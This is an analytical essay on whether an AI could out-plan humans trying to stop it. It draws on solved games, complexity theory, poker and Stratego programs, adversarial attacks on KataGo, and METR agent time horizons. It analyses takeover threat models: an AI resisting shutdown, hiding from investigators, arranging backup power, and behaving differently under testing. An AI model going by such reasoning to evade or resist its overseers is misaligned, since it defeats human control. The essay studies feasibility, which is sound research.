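A computer can sometimes solve a game without examining every position. If it always has a good reply, it can skip positions that only its own bad moves would lead to. Computer scientists therefore distinguish weak solutions from strong ones. A weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that secures it. A strong solution gives the result of perfect play from every position that could arise, including those that follow a blunder.

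Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced a weak solution of checkers in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007). Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Some worked backwards from endings with ten or fewer pieces, and others worked forwards from the start.

Othello, in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them in a line, has about twenty million times as many positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) found that it is also a draw. Takizawa had an existing program, Edax, evaluate 2,958,551 positions with 50 squares still empty, then picked out 2,587 whose guessed results, if right, meant the whole game had to be a draw. Proving those guesses meant solving about 1.5 billion later positions. The search visited 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions in all, only about one in every seven billion. At the search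 speed Takizawa reports, a single 3-gigahertz processor core would still have needed around 1,300 years.

Much of this effort went into positions where one side seemed clearly ahead. Takizawa concludes that a solver can't skip every position whose estimated score passes some threshold and still claim even a near-solution. To guarantee a defense against every human threat, an AI would likewise have to check the threats that look hopeless as well as the ones that look dangerous.

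Takizawa's finished program is a working example of what the strong claim assumes, a single policy that guarantees a result against every policy the opponent could follow. It guarantees only a draw, as in tic-tac-toe, and is not guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's blunders.

*Checkers Is Solved* and Takizawa's paper leave open how to beat fallible opponents. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) addresses this question for a board game already known to be a draw with best play. It sorts the draws into classes so that a program can steer towards those that an opponent will struggle to hold. From positions where best play leads to one particular kind of drawn ending, the program's opponents almost always made a mistake and lost. If careful humans could hold an AI to a draw in a conflict, the AI would similarly have to rely on human mistakes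 to win.

Poker is closer to a real conflict because the players hide their cards. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, covers a two-player version in which the rules fix the size of each bet. This game has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> points at which a player must decide. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for more than two months and produced a slightly imperfect strategy. Its exploitability, meaning how much it loses to the best possible opponent, is about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. Someone who played that opponent's strategy twelve hours a day for seventy years still couldn't be confident of coming out ahead, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved.

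Letting players bet any amount they have undoes this, because it raises the number of decision points above 10<sup>160</sup>. People trying to stop an AI would have many more options than a player choosing how much to bet.

### What the hardness proofs mean

Suppose humans could take any combination of twenty separate measures. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, such combinations, even ignoring order and timing. Each further measure doubles the number. If an AI had to consider every combination separately, a computer a million times faster would let it handle only twenty more measures.

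Growth of this kind is exponential. Computer scientists contrast it with polynomial growth, in which the work increases as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. They usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial. To study chess in these terms, they have to imagine ever larger boards, because ordinary chess has a fixed size and a large enough table could hold the answer to every question about it.

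Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an *n* × *n* board is EXPTIME-complete. This means that any algorithm that can find the winner from every position must take exponential time in the hardest cases. Tromp and Farnebäck note that J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under its basic rule against immediate repetition.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), studied how hard it is to compute the best policy for an agent whose actions have uncertain results. If the agent can always see the true state of its world, as a chess player sees the whole board, it can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. If it sees only partial signs of that state, finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer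 could solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proved that such problems take exponential time, but nobody knows an efficient method, and most experts expect that none exists.

To solve every threat in advance, an agent has to choose what to do after every possible history of signals. An AI that receives one of ten signals a day about what its operators suspect could see 10<sup>20</sup> different histories in twenty days. It can summarise a history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, but thirty hidden yes-or-no facts already allow about a billion states.

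Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that planning under partial observability is undecidable when there is no deadline. No program, however long it runs, can correctly answer for every such problem whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. An AI can often get around this by giving up exactness, as with the nearly optimal version of AIXI. For example, if it values each year's results at a fixed percentage less than the last, it can get within any chosen margin of the best plan by planning far enough ahead.

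An AI might also work through several copies that cannot talk freely because humans watch the network. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied agents that share a goal but each see different things. They proved that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete even with two agents and a fixed number of steps, which means no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. If the copies could instantly share everything they saw, they would count as a single agent and the extra difficulty would disappear. The human defenders also share a goal and have different information, so they face the same problem when they try to coordinate.

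The last of these results concerns equilibria. John Nash proved that every finite game has one, but Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one for the hardest of them, which include this problem. An efficient method does exist when two players have exactly opposed interests, as in matching pennies, provided the computer can write out the game. The result therefore matters most if an AI has to deal with several companies, governments and rival AIs whose interests partly overlap. It matters less if the AI already knows what everyone else will do, because computing a best response to known policies doesn't require finding an equilibrium.

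### Hard in general and easy in particular

Planning is provably hard, but that may not prevent an AI from planning a takeover. Anonymousaisafety, the commenter who coined the "strong Psychohistory assumption", used NP-hard problems to argue that this difficulty limits AI planning. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check efficiently. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The commenter argued that a solar system's worth of computers could not solve even surprisingly small cases exactly within a human lifetime, and therefore expected AI systems to keep experimenting.

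These theorems don't rule out takeover, because they describe the hardest cases in a family of problems, and a particular case can be easy. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard in general, but in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip design. And when distances behave as they do on a map, a well-known method guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, which is usually good enough for planning deliveries.

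Size is not a reliable sign of difficulty either. A coin game that starts with 10<sup>100</sup> + 3 coins has too many positions for any computer to visit, but a child can play it perfectly by leaving a multiple of four, so the first player takes three. Similarly, Tromp and Farnebäck counted more than 10<sup>170</sup> Go positions without listing them. They built up the board one point at a time and recorded only what mattered at the edge of the part already filled. The largest step involved about 3.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> kinds of edge, and the whole count took more than 250,000 processor-hours.

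In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter made this objection to a computational physicist who had called parts of Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario "probably incomputable". The commenter pointed out that the halting problem, which asks whether a program will ever stop, is undecidable in general, yet people can easily tell whether many ordinary programs stop. Another participant observed that complexity theory can't prove that an AI as intelligent as Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, is impossible, since Tao himself exists. Generals and engineers have won wars and built power stations without finding exact solutions to NP-hard problems, and an AI that planned only somewhat better than they do would not need exact solutions either.

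This reply defeats the argument that hardness theorems set a general limit on what an AI could do. It doesn't help the strong claim that an AI could compute the best response to every threat, because that claim includes the hard cases. The reply also assumes that the AI will face typical problems, but an opponent can deliberately choose a hard one.

A person with no hope of outthinking the AI can still give it a problem that it can't solve by thinking. Cryptographers routinely create such problems. Suppose a defender makes a secret key from 512 private coin tosses, which takes a few minutes, and the AI can narrow it down only by trying keys. Even an ideal quantum computer would need about 2<sup>256</sup> steps, the square root of the number of possible keys. A one-kilogram machine running at Lloyd's limit would take about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> years.

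The AI would probably not try to solve it. It could look for a flaw in the software that uses the key, or trick the person who holds it. The physicist gave the example of an AI that has to guess his password from a chat log, and the first objection was that the AI might exploit a bug instead. The commenter compared this to real attacks on encryption, in which people break a provably secure method by measuring how long the computer takes to run it. The proof holds only under the assumptions of its model, as with the hidden coin that an AI might find a way to see.

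The physicist answered that such a reply could be used to defend any claim. Someone could say that a newly started AI in a sealed box might kill everyone within a minute using a burst of gamma rays. If shown that this is impossible, they could say that the AI, being cleverer than us, would think of something else. Both sides have a point. A proof about keys doesn't cover careless keyholders, but anyone who relies on a careless keyholder is no longer arguing that the AI can compute an answer to everything. They are predicting that people will leave an opening, which may well be true, but nobody can establish it from computing power alone.

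### Moves that nobody has listed

Humans can also act in ways the model leaves out. Backward induction needs a list of every legal move, and a conflict has no rule book to supply one. Economists encountered this problem when they studied contracts. The bus company could sign a contract with the city that covers strikes, fuel prices and bad weather, and then find that a pandemic has emptied its buses. If its managers had thought a pandemic possible but unlikely, they would have given it a small probability and perhaps insured against it. If they had never thought of one, they could not have included it in their calculations.

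The standard model of knowledge does not account for this second case. It starts from a list of possible states of the world, and an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state the agent considers possible. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that such models cannot usefully represent unawareness. They assumed a few mild conditions, such as that an agent cannot know that it is unaware of a specific thing. Depending on which further assumption is added, the agent is either aware of everything or, if unaware of anything, knows nothing at all. The expected-utility formula has the same limitation, because it adds up results only over environments that someone has already listed.

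The gap puts a limit on how confident an AI should be. Let *q* be its chance of success if humans stick to moves that it has considered, and *u* the chance that they make one that it hasn't. Its real chance of success then lies somewhere between

(1 − *u*)*q* and (1 − *u*)*q* + *u*

The lower figure applies if every unlisted move defeats the AI, and the higher one applies if none does. In Yudkowsky's 2021 account, the AI waits until its chance of success reaches 99.9999%. If *u* is 5%, an AI with that chance against the listed moves is guaranteed only about a 95% chance overall. More work on the listed moves would barely raise that minimum.

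An AI could still prepare for moves that it can't name. David Kreps began the formal study of this kind of preparation in 1979 by analysing why people value flexibility, as when someone pays extra for a ticket that they can change. They can see that the ticket is worth having without being able to describe what might come up. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1999) similarly argued that the parties to a contract may not have to describe future events, so long as they can foresee what those events might cost or earn them. An AI may never imagine an engineer cutting a cable with a digger, but it can easily foresee that its power might fail and arrange for batteries and a second site.

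Grouping threats by their effects is the best defence of the first premise, since there are far fewer kinds of harm to an AI than causes of that harm. An AI might lose power, hardware, network access, money, secrecy or human helpers, and that list could be fairly complete. But the best response often depends on the cause. If a storm has cut the power, the AI should wait quietly for repairs, but if a suspicious engineer has cut it, waiting may give investigators the time they need. The grouping therefore gives the AI a decent response to most threats, which is closer to the weak claim than to the strong one.

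The AI would also have to decide how much effort to hold back for threats it had not thought of. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for agents who discover a possibility they had never considered. The agent shifts some probability to the new possibility but keeps the old ones in the same proportion to each other, so if it thought a shutdown twice as likely as isolation before, it still does afterwards. The rule does not specify how much probability the new possibility should get, or how much to reserve for those still undiscovered.

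Records of past threats can give a rough estimate of how often an AI would face one it hadn't listed. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose an AI studies a thousand past attempts to stop a computer system or its owners, and thirty of them used a method that appears nowhere else in the record. The estimated chance that the next attempt uses a new method is about 3%, and the chance of at least one new method in twenty attempts is about 46%. These estimates assume that future attempts will resemble past ones, which is doubtful because no one has yet tried to stop a superintelligence, and people who know that it has studied the record would have good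 reason to try something that isn't in it.

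## How search finds strong moves without solving the game

Nobody has solved chess, full-size Go or Stratego, yet programs beat the best human players at all three. They examine a tiny fraction of the possible positions and estimate how good the rest are. An AI in conflict with humans might plan the same way, without listing every threat or computing an exact answer to any of them.

### Skipping replies that can't change the answer

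A traditional chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each position it reaches with a rough formula, such as adding up the pieces each side has left. It then works backwards from those scores, as in the game with the pile of coins. With about 35 legal moves per turn, looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means scoring 35<sup>8</sup> positions, or about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>. At 70 million positions a second, roughly Stockfish's speed in 2017, that would take about nine hours for a single move.

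Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. It then tries a second move and finds that the first reply would win the program's queen. It can drop the second move without checking the other 34 replies, because they could only show that the move is even worse.

The program saves the most work when it examines the best moves first, and none when it examines the worst moves first. In the best case, it has to score only about 3 million positions (twice 35<sup>4</sup>), which takes a few hundredths of a second. The exponent halves because, to prove that a plan works, the program needs only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves and can ignore its other 34 options.

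At best, pruning doubles how far ahead a program can look in a given time. The work still grows exponentially, and looking 16 moves ahead takes at least as much work as looking eight ahead without pruning. Pruning also works well only if the program can guess fairly well which moves are best before examining them.

### Learned judgement

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns this kind of judgement by playing against itself. KataGo, a free Go program, has much the same design, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. A neural network estimates how promising each legal move in a position is and how likely the player is to win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses these estimates to decide which lines of play to explore.

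The search builds its tree one position at a time. From the current position, it follows the moves that look best so far until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network estimates the chance of winning from there, and the program uses that estimate to update the average for every move along the path. Programmers call each pass a visit. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program usually plays the move it has visited most.

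On each trip, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. A common rule is to follow the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average estimated chance of winning after that move, *P*(*a*) is the network's first impression of it, *n*(*a*) is the number of visits it has had, and *N* is the total number of visits. The constant *c* sets how adventurous the search is. With *c* = 1 and a hundred visits so far, three of the legal moves might compare like this:

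| Move | First impression *P* | Visits *n* | Average *Q* | Bonus for being under-explored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The program explores B next, although A has the better average. It will leave C alone for a long time, because the network gave it a low rating and its only visit produced a poor result. This is usually a sensible way to save effort. But if C is the best move, the program may run out of time before the search shows this.

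The search tends to choose better moves than the network would without searching. Training therefore adjusts the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict who won each practice game. The improved network makes the next search better, which produces better training examples, and the cycle repeats.

The resulting judgement can replace a great deal of calculation. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Doubting the AI Mystics* (2019), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in a hundred-game match against Stockfish, which examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. KataGo can play without search by choosing moves directly from its network's output, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it then plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players.

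None of these methods computes a best response. Alpha-beta pruning finds the best move only according to its scoring formula and the depth it searched. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't guarantee even that when the number of visits is limited.

### When a move's value depends on what the opponent believes

Chess programs can give each position a single score because both players see the whole board. In poker, the same bet with the same cards can be good or bad depending on what the opponent expects. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and the AI can bet another $100. Its card beats the opponent's half the time and loses the other half. The opponent can't see the AI's card, and can either fold, giving up the pot, or match the bet. If nobody folds, the better card wins.

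If the AI bets only when it has the good card, the opponent learns to fold, and the AI averages $50 a hand. If it always bets, the opponent learns to match, and the AI gains $200 half the time and loses $100 the other half, which again averages $50. But if it bets with every good card and half of the bad ones, it averages $75 whatever the opponent does. A bluff earns $100 from an opponent who thinks the AI never bluffs, and loses $100 to one who thinks it always does.

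Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain that the value of a decision depends on how the players act afterwards, how they acted earlier and how they would have acted with other cards. The last two matter because they determine what each player can infer. A program therefore has to choose a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for its possible moves, as the player in matching pennies does.

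The standard way to compute one is counterfactual regret minimization, which *SpinGPT* (2025) dates to 2007. The program plays against itself many times, starting from a random strategy. After each round, it works out what every alternative move would have earned and adds the difference to a running total for that move, called its regret. If *v*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) is what move *a* would have earned in round *t*, and *v*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the program's strategy did earn, the regret after *T* rounds is

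*R*<sub>*T*</sub>(*a*) = Σ<sub>*t* ≤ *T*</sub> [*v*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) − *v*<sub>*t*</sub>]

In the next round, the program plays each move with a probability proportional to its regret, and never plays moves whose regret is zero or negative.

In matching pennies, suppose the AI shows heads and the human shows tails. The AI loses a point where tails would have won one, so its regret for tails is 2 and its regret for heads is 0. Next round it shows tails. If the human now shows heads, the AI's regret for heads also rises to 2, and it switches to choosing each side half the time, which is the equilibrium strategy. It won't stay exactly there, but if both players follow this rule, their average strategies over many rounds approach an equilibrium.

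Poker has many decision points, so the program keeps separate totals for each. It weights each point's totals by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead there, assuming the program itself tries to get there. The word "counterfactual" refers to this assumption. The method is proven to approach an equilibrium when two players have exactly opposed interests, and Bowling and colleagues used a version of it to nearly solve limit poker.

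No-limit poker, where players can bet any amount they have, is too large for this to work on every decision. Programs first compute a rough strategy for a simplified game, then improve it by searching during play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that experts who watched a program lose in 2015 concluded that computers were far from threatening them. The program Libratus then beat top professionals by a wide margin, partly with huge bets that strong players had long associated with bad play.

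Beating people doesn't show that a strategy is close to equilibrium. *DeepStack* (2017), which presents another no-limit program, tested three leading earlier programs against an opponent designed to find their weaknesses. All three lost more than they would have by folding every hand. Under one version of the test, one of them, Slumbot, lost about four big blinds per hand, compared with 0.75 for always folding. The same test found no weakness in DeepStack, though it can't prove that there are none.

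A search in poker also has to stop somewhere, and scoring the final positions as a chess program does would ignore how the opponent might adapt. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes a search that lets the opponent choose among several ways of continuing from that point. One is the opponent's expected strategy, and the others lean towards folding, calling or raising. A plan then has to hold up against all of them. Modicum, a program that used this method, needed preparation equivalent to running one processor core for 700 hours. Baby Tartanian8, an earlier champion program, had needed about 2 million hours.

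### Poker with six players

Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built in 2019, uses a similar search in six-player games. Carnegie Mellon University explains that it calculates how it would act with every hand it could hold, then balances its play across those hands so that its bets don't reveal its cards. Preparing its basic strategy took eight days and 12,400 core hours, compared with about 15 million core hours for Libratus. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the Pluribus paper, quotes the paper's estimate that this computing would cost about $144.

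According to TechSpot's *Facebook poker playing AI beats world top pros*, Pluribus won an average of about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, while looking only two or three moves ahead. But *SpinGPT* notes that one top professional finished roughly even against it.

With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy might not protect the player using it. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player chooses a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Three evenly spaced stands form an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly. If each player picks a spot from a different arrangement, two may end up side by side.

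Pluribus therefore had no guarantee of winning, but it won. This is evidence for the weak claim, since an AI facing several governments, companies and rival AIs might also do well without knowing the optimal strategy. But poker players aren't allowed to team up against one opponent, while people trying to stop an AI probably would.

### Stratego, where almost everything is hidden

In the most common form of poker, an opponent can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, few enough for a program to consider every pair. In Stratego, players try to capture each other's flag, and each secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible ways. An earlier industrial project spent millions of dollars on computing without beating the best humans.

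Sokota and colleagues did so with a program called Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. It learns to arrange and move its pieces by playing against itself, making large changes to its strategy early in training and smaller ones later. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the opponent's play so far. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from these predictions and tries out its options against them in about a thousand simulated continuations of 40 moves each. This takes just over a second on one graphics processor.

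Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four in a match against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned money for every win and draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

In Ataraxos's simulations, both players follow the strategy it learned through practice, whoever the real opponent is, so it did not calculate a best response to Niemeijer. A good general strategy was enough to beat him, which again supports the weak claim. It is harder to conclude from the match that Ataraxos has no serious weaknesses, because 20 games against one person are a much less thorough test than training another program to beat it.

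Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report a similar result in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a strategy game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The program was clearly better, but the second opponent still won more than a third of the games, so it could easily have lost a single decisive game.

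### What games provide

All these programs benefit from four features of games. The rules are known, so a program can work out which moves are legal and what each one does. Simulating a game takes little computation, so a program can practise far more than a person could. Every game ends with a clear result. A program can also return to an earlier position and try a different move.

Ataraxos practised on 163 million finished games. A person playing one game a day would need about 446,000 years to play that many. The Ataraxos simulator can also restart a board from the middle of a game, which the program needs to compare several moves from the same position. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion, expecting similar methods to help with strategic problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators.

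In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AlphaZero succeeded partly because it could reset the game. Someone who fires an employee, sues a rival or attacks a power station can't go back to see what would have happened otherwise. Barak and Edelman add that learning from a distant reward gets harder as the number of steps grows, because any step might lead to a dead end. If each step has a 1% chance of doing so, an attempt with 100 steps reaches the end about 37% of the time. An attempt with 1,000 steps does so only about once in 23,000 tries, so the learner would almost never see a success to learn from.

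One reply is that an AI could practise in a model of the world learned from data. In 2020, DeepMind researchers led by Julian Schrittwieser showed that a program called MuZero could learn a model of how a game works and search within it. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi roughly as well as AlphaZero or better, although its search didn't use the rules. Barak and Edelman themselves suggest that systems that generate text and images could produce realistic simulations to help leaders see the effects of their decisions.

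Learned models would supply only part of what a game provides. MuZero learned from millions of games played under the real rules, but nobody has millions of examples of governments responding to an AI takeover. Search also tends to exploit a model's mistakes. If a program compares a million plans and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of success, it may pick a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. The AI could find the error by trying the plan, but humans might then discover what it was doing.

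Some parts of a conflict allow resets. An AI that wanted to break into a computer system could install the same software on its own machine, attack it thousands of times, and restore the original state after each attempt. It could not do this with a particular security guard, who might remember the first attempt. Human planners have no reset either, so an AI could still plan better than they do. But the huge advantage it gains in games, through practice that humans could never match, may shrink where it can't practise this way.

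### How weak players beat the strongest Go program

Even a program with exact rules and unlimited practice can have serious weaknesses in its strategy. Wang and colleagues looked for them in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could feed positions to KataGo's network and see its output, but they had no access to the numbers inside it.

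Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by tricking KataGo into passing too early and ending the game while behind. Training the adversary took about 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. With a simple rule against passing too early, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the adversary.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the corrected version. This one lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and about 96% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, enough to play much better than any human. Even with 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo's original version lost 72% of its games.

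The adversary isn't a strong Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats top professionals, but human amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo player online without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

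For most of a typical game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%, and that estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring. So a very capable program can badly misjudge its chances in situations that an opponent has deliberately created. An AI that waited for near-certainty before striking, as in Yudkowsky's 2021 account, would also need good reason to trust its estimate.

KataGo also fails Yudkowsky's test of instrumental efficiency in these games, because human players can see that the ring is in danger and suggest a better move.

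### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly. The first was the developers' continued training on difficult positions. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new version. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how KataGo's network processes the board. The table shows how new or retrained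 adversaries did against each version, with the undefended 2022 program for comparison.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
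| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. Another adversary beat the version from the arms race 81% of the time at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Each defended program also resisted the attacks it had trained against, and Tseng and colleagues found that blocking a known attack takes few resources compared with finding a new one. They suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

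Most of the new attacks still involved rings, which differed in size, position or the stones inside them. People can handle these variations easily once they understand the idea, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. Another new attack used no ring and got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play.

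Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Methods designed for hidden information could be harder to exploit, because they are built to find strategies that hold up against any opponent. DeepStack's results offer some support for this, but the test it passed was narrower than the attacks on KataGo.

KataGo could beat every champion and still lose to much weaker opponents who found the right moves. This counts against the strong claim far more than the weak one, because an opponent has to find those moves in time. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Their adversarial programs also trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas an AI in a real conflict might learn from its first defeat.

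Defenders might have some of the same advantages as the researchers. A company that has trained a dangerous AI would usually still have a copy, and could use other programs to search it for weaknesses before any conflict begins. The Go expert's wins suggest that people could then exploit those weaknesses even if they were far less capable than the AI. But a copy that knew it was being tested might behave differently, which was never a concern with KataGo.

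## How long a plan today's AI agents can carry through

KataGo only has to choose its next move in Go. To take control of a country, an AI would have to do many different kinds of work in the right order, over weeks or months, and fix whatever went wrong. AI agents come closest to this. They are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and they can act, look at the result and act again.

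### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it runs an agent six times on each task, then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*. The curve has the form

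*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *T*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, which it typically does several times faster than a person would. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault. An AI could divide parts of a takeover plan among its copies, so it wouldn't need a time horizon as long as the whole plan. But it would still have to fit the parts together and revise them when one failed.

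*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced METR's measure in 2025, when the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Its horizon at 80% success was only about 3 hours.

METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. When METR (2026) introduced those tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

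METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

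### How small failures add up

If a plan has 100 steps and each carries an independent 1% risk of failure, as with the dead ends that Barak and Edelman describe, the plan has only about a 37% chance of success. Cutting the risk to 0.1% per step raises that to about 90%. The risk would have to be about one in 100 million per step to reach the 99.9999% chance that the AI in Yudkowsky's 2021 account waits for.

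The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), applied the same reasoning to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = ½<sup>*t* / *T*<sub>50</sub></sup>

so the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows directly:

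*T*<sub>*p*</sub> = *T*<sub>50</sub> × ln *p* / ln ½

If Mythos Preview failed at a constant rate, its 16-hour horizon at 50% success would imply horizons of about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. METR measured about 3 hours at 80%, so the model failed on medium-length tasks more often than a constant rate would predict.

The difference could be measurement error, since at 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, Ord's formula predicts 2.7 hours at 80%. But later studies of other models point the same way. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), an analysis by Hamilton found that failure rates fall as tasks get longer, and Ord has since concluded that his constant rate was probably wrong. Hamilton fitted the curve

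*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* / *s*)<sup>*κ*</sup>)

where *s* sets the scale. With *κ* = 1, this is Ord's original model, and a smaller *κ* means the failure rate declines. Hamilton put *κ* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. The two figures for Mythos Preview correspond to a *κ* of about 0.68, which gives rather different results for high reliability:

| Chance of success | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with *κ* = 0.68 |
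|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 4 seconds |

The bottom rows show how much depends on the shape of the curve, and they are not measurements. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. An agent attempting a task far beyond its horizon is more likely to succeed if its failure rate declines during the task. It would complete a 160-hour task about 4% of the time, compared with 0.1% at a constant failure rate.

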